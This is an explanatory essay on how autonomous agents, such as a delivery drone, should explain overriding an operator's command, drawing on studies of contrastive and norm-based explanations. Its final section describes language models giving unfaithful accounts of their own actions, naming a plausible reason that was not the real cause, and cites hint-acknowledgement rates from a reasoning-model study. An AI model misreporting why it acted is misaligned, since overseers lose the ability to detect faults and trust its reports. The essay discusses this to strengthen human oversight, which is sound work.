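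The timing of an explanation can also affect trust. In *Look who's talking now*, Du and colleagues (2019) gave 32 people in a simulator an explanation before the car acted, an explanation afterwards, no explanation, or an explanation followed by a chance to approve or reject the action. People trusted the car more and had a stronger preference for it when it explained before acting. Workload and anxiety didn't differ. A drone two minutes from the helicopter corridor has time to announce its detour before it turns, but one that swerves to avoid a helicopter doesn't, and should explain afterwards.

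### "Why this rather than what I ordered?"

A contrastive explanation answers the question "Why did you do this rather than that?", where "that" is called the foil. When an agent overrides its operator, the foil is unusually easy to identify because it is the order the operator has just given.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) shows how software can build such an explanation for an agent whose programmers have written its goals and the ways of reaching them as a tree. The software collects three kinds of reasons for an action: the goals it served, the conditions that held or failed to hold, and the agent's preferences among the available options. It then removes any reason that applies equally to the foil.

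His example is an agent that fetches coffee. It can use the kitchen, which requires a staff card, a colleague's office, or a shop. The agent takes its own card and goes to the kitchen. The full explanation for taking the card has six parts:

- it wanted kitchen coffee
- it had its own card
- a staff card was available
- the colleague, Ann, was not in her office
- it preferred its own card to borrowing one
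- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee

If someone asks why the agent used its own card instead of borrowing one, the only relevant parts of the explanation are that it had its own card and preferred to use it. Someone who asks this already accepts the trip to the kitchen, so Ann's absence is irrelevant.

If the person asks only "Why did you do that?", the software has to guess the foil, the alternative the person has in mind. It combines the explanations for all the alternatives it considers possible, which makes the answer longer. In a test on 1,000 randomly generated trees, the typical contrastive explanation hardly grew once the full explanation had more than about ten parts.

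The same filter could shorten the drone's explanation. A full account might cover the mission's purpose, the drone's fuel, the wind, the state of the patrol boat, the choice of the drone over the boat, and the closed corridor. The operator who ordered the drone to fly straight there has already accepted nearly all of this, so the drone would only need to explain that the corridor is closed and that the closure takes priority over the order.

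#### How full explanations compared with none

Winikoff also surveyed people about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. After exclusions, 104 people remained, about 35 in each of three groups. One group got full explanations, another got contrastive ones, and the third got none.

| Median trust (1–5) | Full | Contrastive | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.00 | 3.50 | 3.33 |
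| Search-and-rescue drone | 3.17 | 3.67 | 3.50 |

(Elsewhere, the paper gives the two medians for full explanations the other way round.) Contrastive explanations led to significantly more trust than full ones for both systems. But neither kind differed significantly from no explanation, so the evidence for making explanations contrastive is stronger than the evidence for giving them at all.

In two of the six scenarios, people who got a full explanation were less likely than people who got none to think the system had done the right thing. Contrastive explanations didn't have this effect. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations reduce confidence, and notes that Kaptein and colleagues also found people less willing to follow a system that explained itself. A list of six considerations may also give the reader six things to disagree with, which would be useful if the agent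 had acted wrongly.

None of the survey's scenarios involved overriding a command. Both systems also always behaved sensibly, so the survey can't show whether contrastive explanations help people recognise a bad decision. Winikoff excluded 27 people, about a fifth of those who had passed the attention checks, because their answers to two sets of trust questions didn't match.

People favoured the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two, and had no clear preference in the others. In one pancake scenario, the software explained why the robot had flipped the pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. Readers who had never considered tossing it may have wanted to know why it was time to flip the pancake, but the filter had removed that explanation.

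The drone's operator could have a similar problem, even though the order is known. The operator may accept that the corridor is closed but have expected the drone to stop and ask, so the useful question is "Why did you go around instead of checking with me?" The answer might be that waiting would have let the vessel get too close, or that the mission settings allow detours of up to five minutes without permission. An agent that replaces a command should be ready to explain both why it didn't follow the command and why it didn't ask first.

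#### Could not, or would not?

*Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) offers a model for such follow-up questions. A robot goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one. One rule forbids it to leave with unpaid goods, and another requires it to bring back everything the person wants. The first rule has higher priority, so the robot buys the glasses and leaves the watch.

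Each possible course of action has a cost at every priority level:

cost = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Here v is the number of times the action would break a rule of that priority, and w is the rule's weight. The software first minimises the cost at the highest level and considers lower levels only to break ties, so it won't break a higher-priority rule to avoid breaking lower-priority ones, however many there are.

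A drone might have one rule against entering closed corridors and another to follow the ordered route. The direct route breaks the first rule once, and the detour breaks the second once. If the closure rule has higher priority, the drone takes the detour however strongly the operator insists. If the rules have equal priority but weights of 5 for the closure and 1 for the order, the direct route has a penalty of 5 and the detour a penalty of 1. The drone still takes the detour, but an urgent order with a weight of 6 would send it through the corridor. The operator needs to know which arrangement applies, because insisting could make a difference only in the second.

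When someone asks why the robot didn't do something, the software first checks whether the robot did in fact do it. If it didn't, the software checks whether it could have. If it could have, the software compares the two courses of action and reports whether the alternative would have broken more important rules. The person can then ask how the robot would have carried out the alternative, which rules that would have broken, and why that would have been worse.

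This is demand-driven transparency for a refusal, and it separates "I couldn't" from "I could have, but a rule forbade it". If the drone lacks the fuel for the direct route, the operator needs another vehicle, but if a rule stopped it, the operator may need only permission from whoever made the rule. Kasenberg and colleagues report that their explanations did better than simpler versions on intelligibility, people's understanding of the agent and trust that it would follow its rules, though their shopping task is much easier to follow than a busy mission.

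### What the drone should report, and when

At 14:05, the drone turns to go around the helicopter corridor. Its first message could be:

"I overrode the direct route because helicopter control has closed the helicopter corridor until 14:30 (notice sent 13:10). I'm going around it, which takes 13 minutes instead of 9. You can press Hold to stop, but only helicopter control can reopen the corridor."

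The message takes a few seconds to read and answers the contrastive question before the operator asks it. The table shows when the rest of the information should be available.

| When | Information | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unasked | The drone has overridden the order | Pilots lost track of forced handoffs |
| Unasked | What it is doing instead, and the delay | Drivers drove most safely with both the action and the reason |
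| Unasked | The trigger, with its source and age | More people accepted a repair with a specific reason |
| Unasked | How to stop or reverse the override | People who saw consequences took more decisions back |
| On request | The notice itself, the other routes, and the uncertainty of the arrival time | Full explanations earned less trust than contrastive ones |
| Later review | All sensor readings, settings and rejected plans | None here; long accounts take time to read |

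The case for announcing something unprompted is strongest for the override itself, because an operator who hasn't noticed it can't ask about it. The message should stay on screen until the operator acknowledges it, since they may be dealing with another vehicle when it appears.

The drone should also state at once what it is doing instead. An operator who knows only that the drone has refused the direct route may send the boat as well, or assume that nothing is on its way. If the drone also states the four-minute delay, the operator can decide whether the detour is good enough without having to open a further explanation.

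The trigger is much better stated as a specific reason than as a category. "Airspace restriction" resembles the household robot's vague statement that a request conflicted with existing rules, which fewer than half of participants thought justified the repair. The message should also give the source and age of the notice, because these could show that the override was a mistake. Here the notice is 55 minutes old. If the operator heard on the radio that the helicopter landed at 13:50, the closure may no longer be needed, and one call could reopen the corridor. Putting the notice's age in a closed tab would help only an operator who already suspected the notice was old.

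So the agent's first message should include any fact that could change whether the operator lets the override stand, if it can be stated in a few words. Facts that only support a decision the operator already accepts can wait. The wind speed, for example, belongs in the first message only if the wind was the reason for the detour.

The evidence that an explanation should include how to reverse the override is indirect. In the firefighting simulation, people used the power to take decisions back, but the experiment didn't compare clear and unclear instructions for doing so. The argument is mostly practical, since an operator who disagrees with an override would otherwise lose time searching for the right control. It also depends on what the operator is allowed to do. In this example, the operator can stop the drone but can't send it through a closed corridor, so a "Restore route" button that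 didn't work would be worse than no button.

Supporting evidence should be available on request because the operator has other work to do. Lee and colleagues found some support for this in a second study, in which 24 people interacted with a robot that had substituted one action for another. When the possible harm was minor, participants wanted a brief account first, with details if they asked. When safety was at risk, they wanted the details immediately. Five of the eight who considered safety risks thought the robot should stop and inform them rather than carry out a repair by itself.

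So the first message alone isn't enough for a serious override. Any summary with details underneath can look more thoroughly checked than it is. As one remedy, the agent can show the relevant detail automatically when the trigger is old, when two sources conflict, or when it is taking control from someone who is actively steering.

The later review should keep enough information for someone to work out who or what was responsible, including the exact order, the time of each change and the version of the rules. Contrastive explanations may help here too. Winikoff cites a study by Omeiza and colleagues in which contrastive explanations of a self-driving car helped people assign accountability for a collision or near miss, but didn't improve their understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations.

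### When the operator must authorise the next step

A compulsory sequence makes more sense when the drone has stopped and needs permission to continue. Suppose it hovers at the edge of the corridor and asks to cross, and that in this version of the case the operator has the authority to approve the crossing. Before the Approve button works, the operator must step through three short screens: the closure notice and its age, the last known position of every helicopter nearby, and what the drone will do if a helicopter appears during the crossing.

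Unlike in the detour, nothing happens until the operator decides, so reading the explanation delays the mission but doesn't let an unwanted action continue. The operator is also about to become responsible for a risk to other people. If operators could choose which screens to open, one who felt sure that the helicopter had landed could approve the crossing without seeing the screen that shows a second helicopter approaching.

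Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents. Suppose the sequence takes 10 seconds and reduces wrongful approvals from two to one in every 100 requests. Operators would then spend 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, to prevent one wrongful crossing. That is worthwhile if the crossing would do more harm than the delay, as a near miss with a helicopter surely would. If the only risk were that the drone would have to repeat a photograph, the sequence would waste time.

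This argument assumes that people read the screens. If the sequence is compulsory, an operator who authorises dozens of crossings a day may learn to click through without looking. The agent could reduce this risk by requesting permission rarely and by making the operator enter a detail from the screens, such as the call sign of the nearest helicopter. The operator might still enter the correct detail without thinking about what it means for the decision.

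The sequence is also unsuitable when waiting is dangerous. If the drone is running out of fuel or a helicopter is heading towards it, the drone should act first and then give the four-part message. A drone that is waiting for permission therefore needs a safe default that the operator knows in advance, in case nobody responds in time.

### Does the explanation match the cause?

All of this assumes that the agent's account is true. Suppose the drone's camera mistakes a flock of gulls for an aircraft, and the collision-avoidance software turns the drone away from the direct route. A language model then writes to the operator to explain the detour. It has access to the closure notice but not to the collision-avoidance software, so it gives the closure as the reason. The operator checks the notice, finds it genuine and accepts the detour, so nobody learns that the camera is unreliable.

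An explanation is faithful if it gives the actual cause of the action. Language models' explanations of their own behavior are often unfaithful. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at cases in which a hint changed a model's answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Newer models have since replaced both, so the rates may have changed, but a fluent explanation still doesn't prove what caused an action.

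Explanations that software derives from explicit rules are safer, but they also depend on assumptions. Winikoff's method uses the agent's tree of goals and a list of the conditions that held at the time. If that tree controls the agent, the explanation gives the reasons the agent acted on. In his survey, however, a person rewrote the software's output in English, and a deployed system would need to do this automatically without changing the meaning.

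Kasenberg and colleagues' method assumes that the robot has chosen the best action according to its rules. When someone asks about an alternative, the software can answer that it was impossible, equally good or worse, but it has no answer for an alternative that was better. If a fault made the robot choose badly, the explanation would still assume that it had chosen well. An operator who has been overridden especially needs to know that the robot may have chosen badly.

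It is better to base the first message on a record made when the override happens. The component that changes the command should store the order it received, the order it carried out, the rule or threshold that caused the change, and the value and time of the input involved. The agent can then copy the trigger from this record into the message, and a language model can answer follow-up questions. In the Army experiment, this record would have been simple, because the software transferred tasks when estimated workload crossed a fixed threshold.

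The system should also compare the two accounts. If the record gives "aircraft detected by camera" and the language model gives "corridor closed", the operator should see the recorded trigger and a warning that the explanations disagree. The closure may still be a good reason to stay out of the corridor, but the operator now knows to distrust the camera. Hiding the mismatch could damage the operator's trust if they discover it later. Rui Zhang and colleagues' result suggests that people forgive disobedience with a reason much more readily than deception, and an operator may see a false account as a lie.

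Some agents have no single rule or threshold to record for an override, such as when one neural network turns the camera images, the notices and the operator's order into a change of course. Engineers can instead store the inputs and rerun the decision with one of them removed. If the drone flies straight without the closure notice, the notice made a difference. If it still turns away, they can remove the gulls from the image and try again.

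This test can mislead when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. If both the notice and the gulls are present, removing just one changes nothing, so an engineer might conclude that neither mattered. Only removing both would make the drone fly straight. The tests also take time, so they belong in the later review, and the first message should describe the cause as unconfirmed.

A faithful explanation can still describe a mistake. If the closure notice caused the detour, the message will match the record, even though the helicopter had landed 15 minutes before the drone turned. The operator can use the record to confirm the reason for the detour, but needs to know how old the notice was to judge whether the drone should have made it.
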